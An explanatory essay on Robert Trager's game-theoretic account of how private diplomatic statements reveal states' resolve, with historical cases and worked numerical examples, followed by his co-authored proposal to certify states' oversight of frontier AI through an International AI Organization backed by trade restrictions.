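# Robert Trager's theory of diplomatic communication and its bearing on AI governance

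## Why it is hard to believe a rival's private words

Robert F. Trager is a political scientist who has studied how hostile states communicate and how governments might regulate artificial intelligence across borders. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) when he published *Diplomacy* (2017), a book on what leaders learn from talking to each other. He now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and leads international governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to the Initiative's profile, *Robert Trager*. The profile lists diplomatic practice among his areas of expertise and his proposal to certify states for their oversight of AI among his publications, but it does not connect the two.

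In his review of the book for Maddux, Hall and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-16* (2020), Marcus Holmes quotes its central question: "How can leaders draw conclusions about their adversaries' intentions from mere statements?" Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, such as a private remark between foreign ministers. States invest heavily in such talk. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (2016), Trager's review of the research, reports fewer than 200 diplomatic missions in 1817 and more than 8,000 in recent times. Yet an influential line of theory implies that rivals should learn almost nothing from what these missions tell each other in private.

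### The sceptical argument

Trager's theory owes most to the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) began with the puzzle of why wars happen. Fearon imagined two players dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. Real wars also destroy things that a settlement would have saved, so rational leaders ought to find one.

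One reason two states may miss a deal they both prefer to war is that each knows its own resolve better than its rival does. Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses, even war, rather than give way on an issue. In an extension of Fearon's example, one player's cost of fighting might be $5 instead of $20. That player would fight rather than accept less than $45. An opponent who wrongly assumes the cost is $20 and offers $35 would end up in a war that neither side wanted.

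Fearon thought this explanation incomplete, because the opponent could ask. He wondered why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. His answer was that whoever is asked has a reason to lie. If claiming a low cost of fighting raises the offer to $45, the player whose cost is really $20 will make the same claim. The opponent can foresee this, so it has no reason to raise the offer.

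The argument is that states have private information about their resolve, and a state gets better terms if others believe it is resolved. Unresolved states therefore claim resolve as readily as resolved ones do, so the claim carries no information.

Fearon proved a version of this in a small model. One state seizes as much as it likes of a disputed good, and the other either accepts the loss or fights. Before the seizure, the second state may announce which of its interests it would fight for. If the announcement carries no penalty, the second state does best to say whatever leads to the smallest seizure, whether or not it would fight. Fearon showed that in equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone), the first state seizes the same amount whatever it hears, provided it does not choose the amount at random. The risk of war is therefore the same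 as it would be without the announcement.

The July crisis of 1914 is his main illustration. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but by Fearon's account it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say such things whether or not it meant them. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

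States can also have reasons to understate their resolve. In the same crisis, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany backed Austria, since the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Trager also cites the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a threat should come just before the blow, so that the victim has no time to find allies. A mild tone is therefore no better evidence of a state's plans than a fierce one.

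Fearon allowed in footnotes that cheap talk affects outcomes in some bargaining contexts, and that repeated dealings might support a reputation. Trager argued in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) that Fearon's proof also depends on how the bargaining is structured. In that proof, the seizing state makes a take-it-or-leave-it move. Trager found that cheap talk can be informative when both sides share the gains from avoiding war and when a large demand may fail even though the other side believes the threat behind it. The dispute is over Fearon's premise that an unresolved state always gains by copying a resolved one. If copying sometimes hurts the unresolved state, the rest of his argument does not follow.

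### Costly signals and reputation

Fearon's solution was the costly signal, an act or statement that carries a direct cost for the sender. He listed five common methods: arming, mobilizing, entering a formal alliance, keeping troops in the field abroad, and arranging for the leader to suffer politically at home if the announcement proves false. Such a signal is informative only if its cost would deter a less resolved state from sending it.

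The domestic cost on that list is an audience cost, the political penalty a leader pays at home for taking a public position and then retreating from it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, while the penalty for backing down grows. Leaders learn about each other from their willingness to go on. Since the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat, Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

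Evidence for audience costs is mixed. Trager's review reports survey experiments that found them, including one he ran with Lynn Vavreck in which the penalty grew as the public threat became more specific. It also cites a wide range of work that casts doubt on whether audience costs much influence real crises. Leaders often hedge their public threats, which is odd if an explicit threat would be more convincing.

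Audience costs, even if large, cannot explain private diplomacy, because a remark that voters never hear cannot embarrass the minister who made it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, complained that the focus on costly acts had led scholars to neglect private diplomacy in both theory and empirical work. Fearon himself pointed out that some costly signals are also dangerous. Mobilization, for example, informs the other side precisely because it creates a real risk of war.

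Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) offers an answer that does apply to private talk. In its model, states meet repeatedly in different disputes, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future. Being believed lets a state get its way on the issues it cares about most with less need to fight, so a state with a reputation for honesty hesitates to risk it by bluffing over a minor dispute. This motive for honesty is self-interested and requires neither a domestic audience nor military strength.

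Even with their reputations at stake, states in Sartori's model still bluff over an issue that is worth the risk of exposure but not worth a war. They also fight over more issues than they otherwise would, to protect their reputations. Trager notes that for a wide range of the model's settings, this second effect is large enough that diplomacy makes war more likely. The result also depends on shared expectations. In Sartori's equilibrium, a lost reputation returns by itself with time. Trager and a co-author showed in 2008 that the equilibrium would disappear if rivals instead refused to believe a state until it had carried out a threat.

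Neither answer explains an exchange from 1876. That fall, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied tactfully that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Trager points out that the reply was private, so no domestic audience could punish a retreat, and that it committed Germany to so little that retreating could hardly have exposed a bluff. Even so, from then on Russia firmly expected Germany to support Austria. According to one Russian diplomat, his government dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

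Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, seems to have worried about Russia's response to a threat rather than about reputation, though even a hedged sentence might put some reputation at stake. He wrote in a circular that a tacit threat could push the Tsar into alliances that would harm both countries. An alliance between Russia and France, Germany's enemy in the war of 1870, would have hurt Germany whether or not it later backed down.

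### When free words carry information

Reviewing Trager's book in the roundtable, Sartori writes that any solution must give some states that lack resolve a reason to admit it, even though being thought resolved would win them better terms. If unresolved states tend not to claim resolve, a state that does claim it is probably telling the truth.

A speaker can have reason not to lie even when making the claim itself carries no penalty. Trager gives the example of an employer with two jobs to fill, a well-paid one for an experienced applicant and a badly paid one for a beginner. If the employer cannot check the applicants' histories, everyone will claim experience. But suppose the well-paid job is airline pilot and the other is steward. A beginner who lies about his flying hours may end up flying a plane and crashing it, which would be bad for him as well as for the airline, so the employer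 can put some trust in a claim of experience.

Game theorists call a signal costly only if the sender bears the cost however the listener responds, as when a message costs $100 to send. If the message is free but leads the listener to take $100 from the sender, the signal is costless, even though the sender loses the same amount, because the loss comes from the listener's response. The distinction matters for diplomacy because a listener can respond to a private message as easily as to a public one, so a private message can also lead to such a loss.

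Trager traces his theory to how cautiously leaders make demands. In the preface to *Diplomacy*, he observes that they often worry less about a rival dismissing a threat than about what the rival will do if it believes the threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy told his advisers that he could not simply announce that the United States would attack the Soviet missiles in four days, because the Soviets might announce within three that the missiles had nuclear warheads on them. A leader who speaks despite such a danger reveals how much the issue matters to him.

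A small calculation makes the condition exact. It is a simplification and not Trager's own model. A state can threaten or stay silent. A threat wins a concession worth v with probability q. Otherwise the listener refuses and reacts, perhaps by arming or finding allies, in a way that costs the speaker c. Silence yields 0. The expected value of a threat is therefore

qv − (1 − q)c.

Suppose the concession is worth 10 to a resolved state and 3 to an unresolved one. With q = 0.5 and c = 5, the resolved state expects 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 from threatening, while the unresolved state expects 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. Only the resolved state threatens, so the listener can tell the two apart. If the reaction is milder, with c = 1 and q still 0.5, the resolved state expects 4.5 and the unresolved state expects 1. Both then threaten, and the listener learns nothing from a threat.

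A state gains by threatening when qv is greater than (1 − q)c. Dividing by q gives the smallest value of v at which a threat pays:

v > c(1 − q)/q.

Resolved and unresolved states choose different messages when this threshold lies between their values of v, here 3 and 10. This condition, called separation, makes the message informative. The table shows how separation fails when c or q changes.

| c | q | Threshold c(1 − q)/q | Resolved state's gain (v = 10) | Unresolved state's gain (v = 3) | Who threatens |
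|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −1 | Only the resolved state |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 7 | 1.4 | Both |
| 5 | 0.25 | 15 | −1.25 | −3 | Neither |

With c fixed at 5, separation holds only if q is between one third and five eighths. Trager describes the same balance in words. Even a state that would never follow through has too much incentive to threaten if the adversary is too likely to comply, while a state with aggressive plans does better to hide them if the adversary is too likely to refuse and prepare for war.

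The calculation treats q and c as fixed, although both depend on what the listener believes. Suppose a listener concedes half the time because it thinks only resolved states make threats. Once unresolved states make threats too, the listener has less reason to concede, and q should fall. If c = 1, unresolved states stop gaining from threats when q drops to 0.25. There could be an equilibrium at that point, in which unresolved states bluff some of the time and a threat is still weak evidence of resolve.

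Trager's 2010 model derives the listener's behaviour instead of assuming it. In the model, a Deterrer sends a free message to a Target, which then decides whether to take the disputed action and whether to prepare for conflict. Each side knows its own cost of war but has only a probability estimate of the other's. Silence does not guarantee the Deterrer a payoff of zero, because the Target may take the disputed action anyway. Either side can start a war at the end, so a Target that has armed may still attack a Deterrer that made a threat and then backed down.

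## Four ways private diplomacy reveals intentions, and the evidence for them

*Diplomacy* describes four deterrents to bluffing that work without any concern for reputation, including the risk that an armed Target will attack. In each case, other states' responses harm the bluffer. A threat may cause a breach, a lasting worsening of relations in which the threatened state arms, finds allies or otherwise acts against the threatener. A state that makes a large demand may lose a compromise it would have liked. A promise to defend a weaker state may encourage that state to start a war, and an offer of better terms to a third state invites it to ask for more.

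### Risking a breach

Earlier models usually gave a threatened state two options, to give in or to stand firm. Trager argued that real states have many more. After Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a plan by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, to tie down American resources elsewhere. Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. In November 1941 the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. Japan's leaders found American threats credible, and Trager argues that this is why they chose to destroy the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

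A worked example of Trager's shows how much a threat can reveal when such reactions are possible. The Deterrer's cost of war lies anywhere between 0.15 and 0.75, with every value equally likely, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 1. Only a Deterrer with a cost below 0.235 would really fight if an unprepared Target went ahead, so the Target starts out thinking there is a 14% chance of this. The Deterrer knows that a threatened Target will back down with probability 66% and will otherwise arm and attack. At those odds, a threat pays only for a Deterrer with a cost below 0.42. A Target that hears a threat can rule out all higher costs, and its estimate of the chance that the Deterrer would fight rises to

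(0.235 − 0.15) / (0.42 − 0.15) ≈ 31%.

If the Deterrer stays silent, the estimate falls to zero and the Target never gives way. More than two thirds of the threats in this example are still bluffs, made by Deterrers with costs between 0.235 and 0.42 that would not carry them out. The threat is informative because states less resolved than these do not dare to make it.

Brian Rathbun, writing in Maddux and colleagues' roundtable, doubts that purely rational states would react to threats in this way. He asks why China should respond to US tariffs on its steel by ending its help with North Korea, when that would also damage cooperation from which China benefits. He compares China to a butcher whose car a customer has scratched, but who still profits from selling that customer his best meat. Rathbun thinks the theory works in practice because people are spiteful, which rationalist theory does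 not assume. He counts this among the book's strengths.

Trager replied that a state that expects an attack and will not comply has good reason to seek a protector, or even to strike first, whether or not its leaders are angry. This answers Rathbun when the threat is war, the case the 2010 model covers. It is a weaker answer for the tariff example, because a tariff gives China no reason to fear an attack.

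A resolved Deterrer may hide its plans for fear that its Target will arm, and then attack even though the Target would have given way if it had known of the plans. Trager concluded that wars can happen because resolved states choose not to communicate, even though they could have avoided war by doing so. He calls these diplomatically avoidable wars. In Fearon's account, by contrast, the main problem is that a resolved state cannot convince others of its resolve.

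In some versions of the model, honest threats, bluffs and surprise attacks all occur. The most resolved Deterrers attack without warning, and those with slightly less resolve make threats and carry them out. Deterrers with still less resolve bluff, and the least resolved say nothing and do not fight. Silence is poor evidence of peaceful intentions because the most resolved are silent too. In one case Trager calculates, a threat raises the Target's estimate from 14% to 49%, while silence lowers it only to 13%.

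Trager's example of concealment is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. He thinks that if Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilized its air defences rather than stopped building. The case is therefore a better example of why a state might stay silent than of a war that communication could have prevented. In his simulations, communication makes war less likely overall. In one of them, the probability of war is 14% if the Deterrer cannot communicate and 4% if it can.

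### The scope of a demand

In 1859 the Italian kingdom of Piedmont was inspiring revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that Piedmont demobilize. Under a proposed compromise, Austria would pull its own troops back from the border in return. Austria rejected this privately, and Lord Loftus, the British ambassador to Austria, concluded that there was "not the smallest hope" of Austria agreeing to any such arrangement.

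Trager infers that Loftus reasoned from the scope of the demand, meaning how much Austria asked for compared with the compromises it could have proposed. Austria had passed up terms that Piedmont was much more likely to accept, which on this reading made sense to Loftus only if Austria was ready to fight for more. Trager allows that Loftus may instead have believed that Austria would not want to be caught bluffing, but he points out that this is true of anyone who makes a threat.

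A state that would settle for half has a reason not to demand everything, because its rival might have granted half but will not grant the whole. Suppose an unresolved state, which would never fight over the issue, values a full concession at 8, a compromise at 5 and no concession at 2. Its rival would concede everything with probability a, and would concede a compromise but no more with probability b. Demanding everything is then worth 8a + 2(1 − a), and proposing the compromise is worth 5(a + b) + 2(1 − a − b). The compromise is the better choice when

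3(a + b) > 6a, or b > a.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the unresolved state expects a payoff of 3.2 from demanding everything and 3.8 from proposing the compromise, so it proposes the compromise. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it expects 5 from demanding everything and 4.4 from the compromise, so it bluffs. The numbers are invented, but the comparison comes from Trager's 2013 model. A highly resolved state would rather fight than accept the compromise, so it loses nothing by not proposing it. If the rival is unlikely to concede everything, only highly resolved states demand everything, so the rival can be certain that a state making this demand is highly resolved.

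The risk of losing a compromise, rather than the danger of war, deters bluffing in this model. Only the state making the demand can start a war, so a state that lacks the resolve to fight never has to.

Trager finds a similar choice in the Gulf War. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days and seven, too little time for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. Iraq was unlikely to accept this. It was also unlikely to begin the slower withdrawal without an agreement, since troops leaving prepared positions would be easier to attack. By insisting on the faster timetable, the United States gave up a withdrawal it could probably have had without a ground war. Iraq could infer that the timetable itself mattered a great deal to Washington.

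Rathbun asks why an extravagant demand should put an agreement at risk. In his view, a rational opponent would expect such demands, ignore them and make a counteroffer, so he suspects that talks break down because people take offence. Trager answers with the example of a state that must give up its nuclear weapons programme or face war. Giving up some conventional weapons instead would weaken the state without preventing the war, so it has no reason to make a counteroffer.

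Trager acknowledged that his models depend on each side holding certain expectations about the other. In some situations, more than one set of expectations can sustain itself. If leaders treat every concession as a sign of weakness, it will be one, but if they are open to seeing it as an attempt at mutual benefit, it will sometimes be that instead. He accepted that these expectations may come from past behaviour, culture or knowledge of how people react emotionally. Rational choice theory can therefore explain how a large demand informs a rival once both sides know what to expect, but not always why they expect it.

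A moderate offer also reveals something about the state that makes it. In the 2013 model, a state that would fight for half and a state that would not fight at all both propose the compromise. The rival learns that it is not facing the most determined kind of opponent and has more reason to suspect that it could concede nothing and still avoid war. States still make such offers when a full concession is unlikely, because demanding everything would probably get them nothing.

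Trager applies this reasoning to the 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia. As Sartori summarizes his argument, Britain's first concessions led German leaders to infer that Britain would concede more, and Trager takes Germany's later demands as confirmation. Those demands are weak evidence of what German leaders had inferred, because they might have grown whatever Britain offered. Trager writes in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (2015) that Germany never intended to accept a settlement without annexation.

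An episode from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is better documented. After Prussian forces captured Napoleon III, France privately asked other powers to start peace negotiations and named a range of concessions it would make. According to Trager, the British ambassador concluded directly from these messages that France would yield "almost anything" if it could keep its territory intact, though France's desperate military position made this easier to believe.

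A listener who draws the inference Trager describes may still not learn what the speaker will do. Marcus Holmes argues in the roundtable that Trager uses resolve and intention interchangeably. Austria's refusal of the compromise in 1859 showed that it would not back down, but not that it intended to fight, since it could also have kept negotiating, looked for allies or linked the dispute to another issue. The 2013 model does not capture this difference, because a state that dislikes the settlement it receives can only accept it or go to war. In his response to Holmes, Trager agreed that states sometimes form their intentions while they talk, and noted that no actor in his models knows at the start what it will do at the end. He did not answer the separate objection about resolve.

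Holmes also asks how two rivals can be sure that they agree on what counts as a large demand. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, lost his foreign minister and Egypt's place in the Arab League over his 1977 visit to Israel, yet the Israeli leader Menachem Begin still doubted that he wanted peace. Trager accepts that the two sides must share an understanding of what is large and what is small, but adds that all deliberate communication depends on some shared understanding.

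### Support for a protégé

Sometimes a state threatens war on behalf of a weaker state, which Trager calls its protégé. If the protégé believes the promise of support, it may become bolder and refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted. Its backer may then have to choose between joining a war and watching the protégé lose. A state that does not mean to fight will hesitate to make such a promise if it would rather the protégé accept the status quo than fight alone.

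One set of values from Trager's 2015 model illustrates this. The backer and the protégé want the same outcomes. They value the status quo at 0.7, and an emboldened protégé will demand everything, which is worth 1. In this example, the protégé would win a war alone with probability 0.2, and the adversary will fight rather than concede with probability h. An insincere backer expects 0.2h + (1 − h) from promising support and 0.7 from admitting that it will stay out, so it prefers to admit this when h is above 0.375. A sincere backer would raise the chance of victory to 0.75 but lose 0.2 by fighting, so it expects 0.55h + (1 − h) from promising support. It makes the promise when h is below about 0.67. When h is between 0.375 and about 0.67, only sincere backers promise support, so both the protégé and the adversary can believe them.

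The range shrinks if the protégé is stronger. If the protégé would win alone with probability 0.5, an insincere promise does less harm, so h must be above 0.6 to deter it. If the backer is so powerful that the adversary would surrender everything rather than fight it, a promise of support carries no risk of war, and even a state that would never fight has reason to make one. Trager concludes that a stronger backer can make war more likely because its promises become uninformative.

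The backer and protégé must also have similar interests. Trager observes that Britain might want Belgium to resist an invasion even without immediate British help, because an enemy could use Belgian territory to attack Britain, so Britain would have little reason to avoid giving Belgium false hope. By contrast, he judges that Britain and France would not have wanted Czechoslovakia to fight Germany alone in 1938, so a promise to defend it could have been a strong signal.

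Trager's best evidence concerns Poland in 1939. A British military assessment warned that a pact might encourage "an intransigent attitude" in Poland and Romania and so bring on a European war before British forces were ready. British planners therefore recognized the risk that, in Trager's theory, makes such a promise credible. Hitler argued in mid-August that Britain would not defend Poland, because Poland would have been more "cocky" if it had real British support. He was judging Britain's intentions by Poland's behaviour, much as the theory predicts.

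Hitler's conclusion was wrong, and Britain declared war in September. Trager thinks stronger British support would probably have convinced Germany sooner. Britain had committed itself to Poland's independence but not necessarily to all its territory, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, urged the Poles not to give up on negotiation. Hitler also pointed to Britain's refusal to give Poland financial help, so Polish restraint was not his only evidence, and Trager does not claim it was. Trager wrote in 2015 that researchers had yet to test the model's central predictions statistically.

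### A diplomatic approach

A state that expects a war may try to win over a third state beforehand. According to Sartori's summary of the book, it might offer to form or renegotiate an alliance on terms less favourable to itself. Todd Hall, another reviewer, explains that such an approach is credible because it reveals the state's predicament, which the recipient can exploit by demanding more in return. A state that expects no conflict would be making concessions for support it does not need.

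A simple calculation, which is not Trager's, shows what the recipient can learn. Suppose the sender would lose 1 unit of value by making the concessions, and the third state's support would be worth 5 units to it in a war but nothing in peace. The offer is worthwhile only if the sender thinks the chance of war is above 1/5, so the recipient can infer that it does. The recipient may also guess who the enemy is from the kind of help requested.

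In 412 BCE Sparta recognized Persian rule over the Greeks of Asia Minor, and Persia afterwards supported Sparta against Athens. Trager mentions this to show that diplomatic concessions can matter, but he does not tie it to any of the four mechanisms. It resembles a concession that reveals intentions, but Sparta and Athens were already at war, so the offer can hardly have revealed a hidden plan to fight.

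Rathbun objects here too. If relations between states are only transactions that benefit both sides, he sees no reason why two states drawing closer should threaten those left out, and he compares the result to a cliquish high school lunch table. But a state that gains military support through such a transaction gives its enemy something concrete to fear. The objection is stronger when relations improve generally without any promise of help.

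### What British officials inferred

Individual cases cannot show how often governments learn from each other's words. Trager (2017), in *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, looked for general patterns in the Confidential Print, a record of documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. From the 1850s, the Print included nearly every important Foreign Office document.

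Sartori's review describes two datasets that Trager drew from the Print. The first contains the inferences that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security-related behaviour and intentions of Europe's other great powers. The second lists the security-related demands, offers and assurances that the Print records from European powers other than Britain between 1900 and the outbreak of war in 1914.

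Trager reports in his review of the research that about half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters. According to Sartori, a much smaller share came from military factors such as weapons building and calculations of relative power. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that governments learn only from costly acts, but they don't show that the officials' inferences were correct. Hitler also drew an inference from Poland's conduct in 1939 that misled him.

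The data also bear on the risk of a breach. British officials learned more from the threats of weaker adversaries. One of Trager's models predicts this, because a weak state has more to lose by provoking a stronger one. The finding is harder to explain if threats convey no information. But it could also arise if British officials already expected strong powers to stand firm and so learned less from their threats.

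Sartori doubts that diplomats reliably record why they believe what they do. Officials write to win support for their preferred policy, to make themselves or their embassy look good, and sometimes to make a foreign country look bad. They are often in a hurry and may not know what persuaded them. Foreign ministry staff are also more likely to write about what they learn through diplomatic channels, while military staff write about military matters. This last problem affects Trager's comparison, since a Foreign Office archive may overstate how much Britain as a whole learned from diplomacy.

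Hall worries that a study of officials' recorded reasons would miss the signals that everyone ignored, since prejudices shared by writer and reader could have determined which signals anyone noticed. According to Hall, Trager argued in the book that stated reasons may matter most, because officials need reasons that will win arguments with their colleagues. In his response to the reviewers, Trager conceded that such reasons may be rationalizations, and that what officials left unsaid may be as important as what they wrote.

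## Certifying states for their oversight of AI

A government that regulates its AI companies strictly may lose business to one that does not, and governments may relax their rules for fear that others will. In August 2023, Trager and eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, proposed an international regime to prevent this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) bases the proposal on existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance, not on Trager's theory of diplomacy.

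The central institution in the 2023 proposal is an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would approve a state's system for regulating AI instead of approving companies or models. This approach is called jurisdictional certification. The proposal deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose significant risks to public safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name IAIO for a separate proposal, a forum for debate that might later gain binding powers.

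### How the regime would work

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states will first regulate their own companies, through licences and legal liability, and then help other states set up similar regulators. Next, governments would agree on minimum standards for the risks they share. The EU and the United States differ over privacy, for example, but neither wants a model to help someone make a biological weapon.

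The IAIO would then audit each state to check whether its laws included the standards and whether it could reliably enforce them. A state without the means to supervise AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them, though it would still have to punish violations itself.

Certification would matter because market access would depend on it. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. If a company used a model trained in an uncertified state to design a drug, certified states could refuse to import the drug. They could also stop exporting inputs such as specialized chips to uncertified states. Trager and his co-authors think that world trade rules allow these restrictions, because governments may restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security interests if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. They acknowledge that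 it is debatable whether those rules cover AI at all.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic and a strong version of this enforcement. In the basic version, each certified state chooses whether to restrict trade. Governments often avoid doing so, because the state that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade while others share the benefit. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

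The strong version makes enforcement the default, because the bans apply without any new decision. A government that wanted to spare an uncertified trading partner would have to persuade other states to change the international rules or risk losing its own certification. But someone must still be willing to withdraw certification from a powerful member that ignores its own law.

To illustrate what the standards might require, the 2023 report sketches licences for models, companies and data centers. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations. A data center with more than 1,000 high-end chips would also need one, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The two numbers fit together. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, 1,000 chips reach the model threshold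 in

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The model threshold was low even in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4, released that March, at 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the threshold with 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. California's 2025 law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By that standard, a current frontier model takes at least 100 times as much computation to train as the 2023 threshold.

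A regulator that wants to cover only frontier models would have to keep raising the compute threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time.

### The precedent in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it doesn't. Because the FAA judges the country's oversight rather than the individual airline, even a careful airline can lose access if its government's oversight is poor.

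ICAO also helps states improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four countries provided training there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way, and other states can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, also checks whether a country's laws work in practice and publishes lists of countries whose measures are weak.

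Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly in that time, so the figures cannot show how much ICAO contributed. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that states adopt rules under such pressure, but Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

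### Whether a state would join

Suppose a mid-sized state's companies earn 10 units a year from AI exports, and its AI imports are worth 4 units to it in total. Certified states buy a share m of those exports and supply the same share of those imports. Certification would cost the state 3 units, to pay for a regulator and cover its companies' compliance costs.

In the basic version, suppose that only half of the certified markets actually impose the import ban. Joining then protects exports worth 5m and is worthwhile if 5m > 3, or m > 0.6. In the strong version all certified markets impose the ban, so joining protects exports worth 10m. But the state must now refuse imports from uncertified states, which costs it 4(1 − m). Its net gain is

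10m − 3 − 4(1 − m) = 14m − 7,

which is positive when m > 0.5.

| Certified states' share of its AI trade (m) | Gain from joining, basic version | Gain from joining, strong version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | −4.2 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

With these illustrative values, the strong version is harder to launch, because early members give up trade with most of the world, but it is more attractive once many states have joined. The 2023 report describes the same trade-off and warns that the strong version could unravel. If m is 0.7 and a market that accounts for 0.3 leaves, m falls to 0.4 and this state does better to leave too. Its exit lowers m further, and some other members may follow. Trager and his co-authors thought the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade, which might reduce the regime to its basic version or end it. *Governing dual-use technologies*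 (2024) cites the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of how much an agreement can depend on a key state's commitment.

Access to chips could sustain the regime. If certified states also control a supply of chips worth 3 units a year to the imagined state, that state gains 1.6 by joining the strong version, even when m is 0.4.

### Why states, and why civilian AI

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can require access to its internal workings and training methods, which companies and their governments guard closely. Trager and colleagues thought these secrets would probably spread if an international body inspected the most advanced companies directly. National regulators can keep most of that information within their own countries. They can also act quickly, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refers violations of nuclear safeguards to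 the UN Security Council, where the interests of the great powers often conflict.

Certifying states also closes a gap in rules that apply to one market at a time. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by the scholar Christoph that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply full safety documentation only where the law demands it. Under the IAIO's rules, market access would depend on how the state where the company trained its model regulates AI, so extra documentation from the company would not be enough.

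Certifying a state does not guarantee that its models are safe, because even a diligent regulator's tests could miss a danger. As Scholefield and colleagues point out, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify that a particular system is safe.

The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and his co-authors gave civilian AI priority because private companies were building most of the leading models, governments were already discussing rules for them, and arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They hoped that civilian rules would later help with military ones.

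Under this definition, a government could avoid the rules by bringing a project under military authority, and it would have more reason to do so if certification became strict.

### Rivalry, secrets and software

The major powers all gain from safe air travel, and the states with nuclear weapons share an interest in keeping others from acquiring them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers' interests diverge more over AI, though they expect all to want to prevent global catastrophes. To address this divergence, they propose giving the most advanced AI states more say in running the IAIO, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. This might persuade those states to join, but it would not make them agree once they were members.

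Some scholars doubt that states can create any such institution soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who point to geopolitical competition, differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and the time it takes to negotiate agreements. They expect short-term progress to come from nonbinding agreements and declarations of principles. The 2023 report also allows for a modest beginning. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players. A small group could move faster and share information more freely, but states outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

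Governments might also use the IAIO to spy on rivals' companies. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces this danger, but the standards could still reveal secrets, since setting them well can require knowledge of the latest methods. Trager and colleagues recommend copying the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as nondisclosure agreements and private briefings for its director general. They concede that leading states would still withhold some information that the public interest requires them to share.

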